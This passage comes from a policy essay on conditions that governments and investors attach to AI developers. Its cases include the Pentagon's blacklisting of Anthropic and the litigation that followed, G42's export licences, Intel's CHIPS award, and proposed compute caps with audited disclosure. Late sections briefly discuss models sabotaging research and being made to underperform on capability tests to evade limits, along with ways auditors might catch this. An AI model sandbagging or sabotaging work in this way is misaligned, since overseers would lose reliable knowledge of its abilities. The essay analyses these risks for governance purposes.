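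According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

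The department could check compliance by reading the contract, but Anthropic could not check whether the department respected the restrictions. It could not see what staff typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The fight over the restrictions looks odd, since they were a promise by the customer, but it was at least partly about who had the right to decide. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reports that Pentagon officials said they did neither of the forbidden things but would not let a private company dictate terms.

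On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might label it a supply chain risk, a designation created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

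Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military work.

Losing the agreement alone would have hurt Anthropic very little. It was worth $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported that February. But Anthropic estimated that the blacklisting could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The loss estimates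 are Anthropic's own, but the government did not rebut them in court.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had income from other customers. A start-up with the same principles that relied on the Pentagon for most of its sales might have signed. But money cannot fully explain the decision, because at the time accepting seemed to avoid the risk of losing billions. Judge Lin read a later government filing as conceding that accepting would not have saved Anthropic, since the department said it would still have feared secret changes to the model. A threat can change behaviour only if complying removes it, so if her reading is right, this one gave Anthropic little reason to comply.

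The department had alternatives too. Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a message to staff, though OpenAI is a direct competitor. Yet the department still wanted Claude, and the government's later contacts with Anthropic made its willingness to do without the company less believable. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here". News reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

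Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, by two votes to one |
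| Practical effect | Blocks the order to agencies and the wider contractor boycott | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from Pentagon work |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its models. She stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. A government that wanted more safeguards could also buy elsewhere, but the First Amendment would likewise bar it from punishing a developer for speaking out.

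The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send the department updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

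The government has a reasonable concern, despite its insults. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that the armed forces depend on. But that is an argument for switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials who fear that developers will avoid setting safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for doing so.

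On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, while other agencies remain free to use the model.

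Anthropic has therefore kept its two restrictions but lost most of the department's business. Its refusal did not stop the department from using AI for the forbidden purposes, since it could look for a supplier that would allow them. A developer with good alternatives to a contract can refuse to drop its rules, but it cannot make the customer follow them.

### Why investors seldom ask for safety

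Investors are willing to attach milestones to AI funding. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt of new computing capacity came into use. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of it depending on certain conditions. The Information reported that these might include a stock-market listing or the achievement of AGI. If that is right, Amazon offered OpenAI more money for reaching the kind of capability whose development many safety proposals would slow.

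An investor can also weaken an existing safety commitment. In its charter, OpenAI says it will stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values and is close to building AGI first. According to Tech Brew, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made a clause of this kind his main safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project.

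This is partly because investors bear the cost of caution but receive little of the benefit. Suppose a fund owns 2% of a developer, and a safeguard would delay a product and reduce the company's value by $5 billion. The fund loses $100 million. If the safeguard prevents $20 billion of expected harm to the public, the fund receives almost none of that benefit. An investor that owns shares across the whole economy would benefit more, because a disaster could damage its other holdings. But it would share that benefit with every other investor, so it might prefer to let one of them argue for the safeguard.

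Competition to invest also discourages investors from setting safety milestones. A leading developer usually has more willing investors than it needs, so an investor that asks for a milestone can lose its place to one that doesn't. Existing shareholders have another reason to avoid such terms, because withholding the next payment could reduce the value of their shares. Investors also want conditions that a court could enforce. A lawyer could easily prove that OpenAI had missed a restructuring deadline, but would struggle to prove that a safety case was inadequate.

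Stock-market investors have even less chance to negotiate, because they buy shares on the same terms as everyone else and can only vote or sell. They may not object to caution, since Anthropic's shares rose the day it announced its training delay, but accepting a delay is different from requiring one. Some investors have supported safeguards without putting conditions on Anthropic's funding. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Omidyar Network and several socially minded investment groups among those who backed Anthropic in the appeals court.

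The publicised terms of the largest funding rounds concern growth, control and timing. Private agreements could include safety conditions, since large investors rarely publish their full contracts, but an investor that had won such a condition would have good reason to advertise it.

One philanthropic funder came closer to tying its money to safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about risks from advanced AI, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over safety and did not need a profit. But a board seat does not make funding depend on safety milestones, and the grant was soon far smaller than the billions OpenAI raised from Microsoft. Microsoft later accepted security terms when it invested in the Emirati company G42, though the American government had its own reasons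 to insist on them.

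## Government conditions on chips, building sites and public computers

The US government had leverage over G42 before Microsoft invested, because American companies have needed an export licence since 2023 to sell the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. A developer that dislikes an investor's terms can usually find another investor, but a company that is refused a licence can't legally buy the same chips elsewhere.

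### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates' national security adviser oversees it. In early 2024 it used telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese firms. Its holdings included an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to Total Telecom's *Microsoft pours $1.5bn into Emirati AI amid US-China power struggle*. American officials feared that Chinese spies could use the Huawei equipment as a back door. One lawmaker wanted sanctions on G42, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China* (2024).

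In February 2024 G42 announced that it would sell its Chinese holdings. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). ThePrint, citing the New York Times, wrote that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The New York Times also reported that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*.

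Xiao's remark suggests that G42 would have kept both sets of partners if it could, so this was probably more than a selection effect. The prospect of American technology also explains G42's choice better than Microsoft's money does, because Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over a trillion dollars but could not buy a substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

Outsiders have had more trouble finding out how completely G42 changed. The company did not disclose how much it sold. According to press reports, a fund with Chinese investments passed from G42 to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company with the same chairman. If so, the same man kept influence over those investments, which is close to paper compliance. In July 2024 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before Microsoft sent it advanced chips or model weights.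 An inspector could look for Huawei equipment in G42's server rooms, but the public has had to rely mostly on statements from the companies and governments involved.

The demands grew in 2025. In May, the United States and the Emirates announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with America's and to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Bloomberg reported in October that the Commerce Department had issued the first chip licences under the agreement after the Emirates made firm investment plans. In November, the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

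Those requirements are meant to prevent diversion, in which chips, or access to them, reach buyers whom Washington has barred. They don't address model safety, so a company could account for every chip it bought and still use them to train a dangerous model that nobody had tested. Microsoft (2024) wrote that both companies in the 2024 deal would follow laws on responsible AI, as well as those on trade and security, but a promise to obey existing laws doesn't set a test that a model has to pass.

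A government could attach such a test to the same licences. Chips age quickly, so a company that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep applying for licences for new ones, and a government that issues them in batches always has another batch to withhold. The main difficulty is that Washington also wants other things from the Gulf, such as investment and distance from China, and each of these demands leaves it with less leverage on safety.

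### Federal land with a testing agreement

President Biden came closer to setting a safety condition on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered companies federal land for data centres big enough to train frontier models. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites, choose winning bids by the end of June, and aim for full operation by the end of 2027.

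The winners would have owned their data centres but paid market rent and all the costs, including the government's environmental reviews. They would also have had to supply enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. Two of the lease terms concerned safety:

- The tenant would follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights.
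- The data centre's owner or operator would sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested AI models. The agreement would support joint research and evaluations of models built or run at the site, to look for national-security and other serious risks.

The second term required access for evaluators but did not require a model to pass their tests. If the evaluators had found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the order would not have obliged the tenant to stop training or give up the lease. The developer might not have signed the agreement, because the order allowed one company to own the data centre and another to work there. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so the security standards would have been the larger change for them.

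Developers could also build on private land, as they usually do. The government was offering faster permits and help with electricity connections, which are valuable but not essential. A company that disliked the terms could have built elsewhere, more slowly.

Scotland attached a clearer consequence to its leases of seabed for offshore wind farms. Bidders in its ScotWind programme state how much they will spend with suppliers in each location. According to *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023), a bidder that spends less than 25% of its commitment does not get the final lease. This threshold is low, but the bidder has to meet it before getting the lease, and anyone with the accounts can check whether it has.

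President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days, so it is not known how the American terms would have worked. The replacement order, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offered federal land and added the prospect of loans, grants and tax incentives. A project could qualify by committing $500 million of investment or by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order had no model-evaluation term, although individual leases could include one.

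The next day, the Energy Department named four sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, as MeriTalk reported. It invited proposals for all four between September and the end of October, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. The government was still offering building sites, but it no longer required every tenant to agree to model evaluations.

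A developer that had started preparing for Biden's terms in January would have wasted some of its effort, and other developers may remember that. In the decision rule, the chance that the provider withholds (*w*) cannot be higher than the chance that the condition still exists when the check happens. Suppose developers think a rule has a 30% chance of surviving the next election. Even if detection is certain and officials are determined, *d* × *w* is then at most 0.3, below the 0.5 needed to make honesty the better choice in the example with no penalty.

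Biden's order came too late for his officials to get leases signed before he left office. Signed leases might have protected the terms, because a new president can revoke an order more easily than a contract, although a contract is not always much safer.

### Intel trades its milestones for shares

In November 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion under a signed contract. The money came from the $39 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside to help companies make semiconductors in the United States. The department said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024) that it would pay Intel as the company completed construction, technology, production and commercial milestones. The government had reduced the award from a preliminary $8.5 billion after Intel delayed completion of its plans, according to IndustryWeek's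 *Intel, Commerce Department Finalize $7.9 Billion Chip-Making Grant*.

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) tied payments to milestones, each with a final deadline. Intel could receive up to $3.94 billion for its factories in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio and $500 million for New Mexico, plus $65 million for training workers. After finishing a milestone, Intel had to send proof and invoices, and the department would pay within 30 days of approving the request. No payment could exceed what Intel had spent or the percentage allotted to that milestone. If a project made unexpectedly large amounts of cash, Intel would share some with the government, up to 75% of the grant money that project had received.

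The first payments probably did little to change Intel's behaviour. A government official said Intel would qualify for at least $1 billion in 2024 for milestones it had already reached, according to Bend Bulletin's *Intel gets $7.9 billion chips award for US factory expansion* (2024). Intel had done that work before the contract existed, though it may have reached the milestones sooner because it expected a grant.

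By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, all of it before Trump took office. It billed another $850 million between April and July but was not paid, according to 3D InCites' *Intel Ohio is started, but when will it be finished?* (2025). On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for the unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed a week later, lists what happened to the original terms.

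| Term of the original award | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Complete each milestone before payment | Removed |
| Share cash above a threshold with the government | Removed |
| Follow the award's workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Keep CHIPS money out of dividends and share buybacks | Kept |
| Limit expansion in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |

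Intel received the remaining $5.695 billion, 72% of its original award, at once and without having to meet the milestones previously required. Intel did certify that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. But the milestones were meant to get Intel to finish the factories and produce chips in them, and spending money on construction does not guarantee either.

By paying Intel, the government gave up its right under the original contract to hold back up to $1.5 billion until the company met the milestones for its Ohio factory. In February 2025 Intel had postponed the factory's opening from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, as reported in Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025). The share deal cannot have caused that delay, because it came six months later. When a senator pressed Intel about the project in the autumn, the company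 would not give a firm schedule and cited its "flexibility to adjust timelines based on customer demand", according to Invezz's *Intel delays Ohio chip plant to 2030 as state pushes for answers* (2025).

Intel's importance made strict enforcement unattractive. In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called it the only company that both develops and makes the most advanced processors in the United States. If Intel had run short of cash and missed a milestone, withholding the grant could have delayed the factories further. South Korea faced the same problem with its large industrial groups. Mazzucato and Rodrik describe how the government offered rescue packages to struggling groups after 1979, and how the groups' debts later made them "too big to fail".

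But the government also had leverage, because it was holding money that Intel needed, and Trump later took credit for pressing the company to accept the deal. He seems to have wanted shares more than milestones. For a company deciding whether to take a contract's milestones seriously, the reason matters less than the fact that the government dropped them nine months after signing.

The deal also added new incentives, set out in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August. For five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At a market price of $30, the discount would be worth $2.4 billion to the government, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Enforcement doesn't depend on an inspector whom Intel could mislead, and the government would profit from enforcing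 the condition instead of having to stop a project it wants.

The Secure Enclave money still depends on that programme's own conditions. Intel has set aside 158.7 million shares, which go to the government as the payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, the government gets half of the remaining shares for free. In the worst case, that would be about 79 million shares, worth $1.6 billion at $20 each. This resembles the penalty *F*, except that it applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, even if the government is at fault.

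As an Intel shareholder, the government now has less reason in some ways to be strict with the company, because it loses money if a punishment lowers the share price. If a government took a similar stake in a frontier developer, officials deciding whether to delay a dangerous training run would face the same conflict.

### Stricter rules for larger shares of a public computer

A government that owns a supercomputer can set conditions on its use without an export licence or a construction contract. In 2022, the United States was planning the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give academic researchers computing power and data. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, suggested stricter safety requirements for researchers who wanted more compute.

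In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) described how conditions on the use of public computers might vary with a project's size. A small project would explain its plans and sign a code of conduct, and staff would occasionally check that it was using the chips as promised. A large project would go through a longer review and follow a federal framework for managing AI risks. It might also need an outside audit, a "red team" that tries to make the model misbehave, or rewards for researchers who find flaws. Its developers might have to offer the model through a monitored online service so that users could not download it.

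Heim and Anderljung used compute to set the tiers because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because nobody can reliably predict how people will use a general model. They suggested setting the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in a leading model's final training run. The threshold would vary by field, since a leading protein model needs much less compute than a leading language model.

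Researchers could sometimes avoid the threshold by splitting up their work. If the stricter tier starts at 100,000 chip-hours, a laboratory that needs 120,000 might submit three applications for 40,000 each, under different professors' names. To catch this, the staff would have to add up related projects, and they would still miss any compute that the laboratory rented privately.

In 2023 Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, a group that included GovAI researchers, made a similar proposal for Britain in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They complained that the official review had devoted only a short paragraph to the risks of compute-heavy AI. They wanted larger allocations on the planned UK AI Research Resource to require evidence of responsible use or an outside review. They also suggested requiring cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers, which would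 cover developers that never use a public computer.

Public programmes review their users. The American pilot, launched in 2024, asked applicants to propose a research project, and its first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. Britain also allocates time on its machines through applications. In 2025 the European Union's AI Factories, which give start-ups and small firms time on supercomputers, had a quick route for up to 5,000 chip-hours, another for up to 50,000 and a fuller evaluation for larger requests. This system is tiered like GovAI's, but the extra scrutiny mainly concerns whether a project deserves scarce computing time, so a strong proposal for a hazardous model might do well.

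Tiered access would have little effect on frontier developers because they don't need the public machines. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, draws about 5 megawatts. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about 380 times as much capacity at the end of 2025. In 2022, Heim and Anderljung noted that private laboratories had built every AI system that had set a record for training compute since 2016.

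University researchers have far fewer alternatives to public computers. A language model that cost Google an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train in 2022 was already beyond most academic budgets. If a public programme required an audit for a large allocation, many professors would have to accept it or give up the project. The condition would therefore have the most influence on people who are unlikely to build the most dangerous general models, and it could slow some research into those models' faults.

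There is still a case for reviewing small projects in a few fields. Heim and Anderljung cite a drug-discovery AI tool that researchers showed could be used to design toxic substances. A university group could build something similar with far less compute than a frontier language model needs. For these projects, the subject of the research may be a better trigger for review than the number of chips.

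### Comparing the conditions

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik classify the conditions governments attach to industry support by four features: the behaviour the government wants, whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, how the parties share risks and rewards, and how compliance is measured. The behaviours they list are making products widely accessible, steering work towards a public goal, sharing profits, and reinvesting profits.

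| | G42 | Federal sites | Intel's original award | Tiered public compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour wanted | Steering away from Chinese suppliers | Steering towards security, testing and clean power; access for start-ups | Steering towards American factories; reinvestment; profit-sharing | Steering towards careful research |
| Terms | Negotiated | Set by the order, with details left to each lease | Some fixed by law, others negotiated | Fixed for each tier |
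| Risks and rewards | Microsoft invests and gets shares | Tenant pays all costs | Government pays part of the cost and may share large gains | Public pays for the compute |
| Measure | Equipment, ownership and security reports | Signed agreement and security standards | Dated milestones and invoices | Spot checks and outside reviews |

Mazzucato and Rodrik use a narrower definition of conditions. If a government subsidises factories and the company builds them, they call this the ordinary effect of the subsidy. A condition must require something the company would otherwise treat as an extra cost, such as training workers or polluting less. By that definition, Intel's workforce and profit-sharing terms were conditions, but its construction milestones hardly were. The distinction matters for AI because a provider can easily mislabel a milestone that helps the developer build faster as a safety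 requirement.

The original Intel award does well on the fourth feature. It had dates, amounts and documents, and it would be much easier to establish whether Intel had installed a machine than whether a model was aligned. The milestones still did not stay in force. G42's terms were vaguer and partly secret, yet they seem to have changed what the company did, because the US government kept control of the next licence and remained concerned about China under two presidents. The classification covers how a government checks compliance but has no separate category for whether the government will still want to enforce the terms later.

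It also has no separate category for conditions about foreign rivals. neiscenter's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* adds a "geopolitical" type, which restricts who can take part, where production can expand and how intellectual property can be transferred. All of G42's main terms are of this type. So are most of the restrictions that Intel kept, which suggests that support in Washington for limiting China was more durable than support for the award's other aims.

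Mazzucato and Rodrik aim to describe conditions and do not estimate the effects of most of their cases, but one British scheme provides better evidence. Regional Selective Assistance paid companies to invest in poor areas. It first gave them just enough to launch a project, then released the rest as they met targets for jobs or spending. Criscuolo and colleagues compared areas before and after European rules changed how much support each could receive. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. Almost all of the effect came from smaller firms, while larger firms took the money and changed little.

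## Proposals to fix the share of compute spent on capabilities and safety

A government that licenses chips or leases land to a developer usually lets the developer divide its compute as it likes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. In November it added a maximum share for capabilities R&D and a way to check these shares.

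### Minimum shares for customers and published research

The most drastic of the August options is a temporary pause, in which developers could use their compute only to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until the government can enforce something more flexible, such as minimum shares. Minimum shares of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research would leave only 5% of compute for capabilities R&D.

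These figures don't quite work if they apply to every chip a developer has, because some chips are always broken, held as spares or not yet switched on. In an example report that members of the group published in November, 7% of compute was idle, which is more than the 5% left over. A regulator would have to calculate the floors from the compute in use.

The customer floor lets a developer keep earning money while it does less research, but a developer could exploit it by selling compute to a friendly company, counting this as serving a customer, and buying back the training data the company generated with that compute. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data.

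The safety floor is harder to enforce because much research is both safety and capabilities work. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. The developer knows far more than any regulator about which benefit it wants. The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the code and results of everything they do with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used it for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would only have to check that the company published the work, without deciding whether it was about safety.

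This deterrent depends on how much a company values secrecy. A developer that already gives its models away might willingly publish capabilities research and count it towards the floor. Requiring publication can also make the safety work less useful, because the best experiments may use the company's newest models and private code, which it won't want to reveal. Under the August post's proposal, companies could keep some code secret, such as code revealing a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions. Auditors would still make sure that companies published any capabilities progress.

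Because nobody has tried this, the minimum safety share would start at about 5%, low enough that a regulator could accept a company spending all of it on capabilities. It would rise to about 25% once the rules were producing safety research without much capabilities progress. The alternative is to keep the research private and have auditors judge whether it is safety work and how much any capabilities findings are worth to the company. That would protect trade secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

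### A monthly limit on risk

A developer could meet both floors and still give a badly behaved model free access to its data centres. Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have a regulator limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

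That figure comes from the 18-month scenario that Gan borrowed, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. The AI Futures Project guesses that good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. But regulation would also slow the companies down. If the same progress took 30 months, the total at 1% a month would be about 60%, so the monthly ceiling would have to be lower to keep the total near 40%.

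The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, even though a plane crash does far less harm than the end of human civilisation would.

Under a risk ceiling, a company can do more research if it takes precautions that lower its risk. For example, it could withdraw a model it catches trying to sabotage its research, or choose a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. Neither precaution would allow it to do more research under a fixed compute share.

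Nobody could tell from experience whether the assessors were right, because even a company running a 3% monthly risk has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. Companies would lobby for lower estimates, and an assessor who gave in to them might never be proved wrong. METR's existing risk report, which the August post mentions as an early model, contains no numerical estimates. The AI Futures Project calls the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system but thinks it would take more preparation than the floors.

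### A 15% cap on capabilities R&D

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a cap on capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for the rapid progress they expect once AI systems do most AI research. The estimate comes from a model built on uncertain assumptions, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to set up something stronger.

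A much simpler calculation gives a similar delay. In their example report, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D and another 2% serves customers whose data the developer then trains on, making 66% in total. A 15% cap would cut this by a factor of 4.4. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, capabilities R&D under the cap would have about as much compute as it would have had a year earlier without the cap. The calculation does not include the growing contribution of AI systems to research, and the delay would be longer if compute grew more slowly.

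The table shows the example report, Larsen and Dean's version with capabilities at 20%, and a version with the 15% cap that divides the freed compute in the same proportions.

| Use of compute | No cap | Capabilities at 20% | Capabilities at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer work used for training | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% | 54% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 12% |
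| Safety and other non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Even with the 15% cap, this company would fall well short of the August floors of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. The cap is less demanding because the company can choose how to use the compute it can no longer use for capabilities. It could give all of that compute to customers without adding any for safety.

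### How a company would account for its compute

A cap or a floor is of little use unless someone can check that companies follow it. Under the proposed method, verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a company would regularly report how it uses its compute and an independent auditor would check the report. The proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), divides the work into four steps.

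The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, it also lists the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer work, it lists the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it will feed into training. For customers who pay for a service that keeps no transcripts, the log would show how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

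The company then adds up the hours and classifies the jobs. A new chip can do far more work per hour than an old one, so the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100-equivalent hours. If a company spends 100,000 hours on old chips serving customers and 100,000 hours on new chips training models, training takes 50% of the raw hours. But if each new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones, training takes 71% of the compute.

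AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities. Dean and Larsen define capabilities broadly, as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That includes training, experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They concede that many cases are unclear. Under their definition, a company that isn't sure about a job should usually count it as capabilities, which reduces how much the company can gain by calling it safety research.

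The next step is a published report, perhaps every two weeks. It would include the shares, the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled from the company's own description.

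Finally, an outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen would begin by making the reports part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures or another channel with serious liability for false statements. They expect that if chief executives might be personally blamed for a wrong figure, they will have the company check it before reporting it.

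The auditor would need extensive access, and a complete record of a company's experiments, code and datasets would be among its most valuable secrets. According to thezvi, AI companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

### Where the accounts could go wrong

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because once a report determines how much research a company may do, the company has a strong reason to find the report's weak points. They especially worry about two, and note that both could arise without anyone lying.

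An auditor could verify every entry in a developer's compute log and still miss work done on someone else's chips. A partner might run experiments and share the results, for example, or sell the developer data it generated on its own chips. Dean and Larsen would have each company state explicitly that it has no such arrangements, so that hiding one would require a false statement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must also verify how many chips a company has, since an accurate breakdown of 80% of its compute doesn't show how it uses the other 20%.

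The other weak point is that jobs can be mislabeled. Someone could describe a training experiment as a safety test, or a team might mistakenly believe that its work was mostly about safety. The broad definition of capabilities and the random sample of projects help, but a person who knows the rules can still write a description to fit them.

The August post describes two further problems. A company could generate large amounts of training data before a limit took effect and save it, so its reported share would fall while its research continued to benefit. The post suggests no remedy for this. A company could also make its models deliberately underperform on tests of their ability to do AI research, if high scores would lead to tighter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to reveal any hidden ability, and by having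 AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

Dean and Larsen claim that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. If it means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. By the simple calculation above, the delay would then shrink from about 12½ months to a little under ten. An error of that size would weaken a cap without making it useless. It would be a much bigger problem for the 5% safety floor, since a company could report the full 5% while using no compute for safety.

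### Waiting until AI reaches a threshold

Lifland distinguishes limits that always apply, such as a permanent 10% cap, from limits that depend on a risk assessment or a model's abilities. A limit that starts later is less of a burden if the danger never arrives, but someone has to decide when the danger has arrived.

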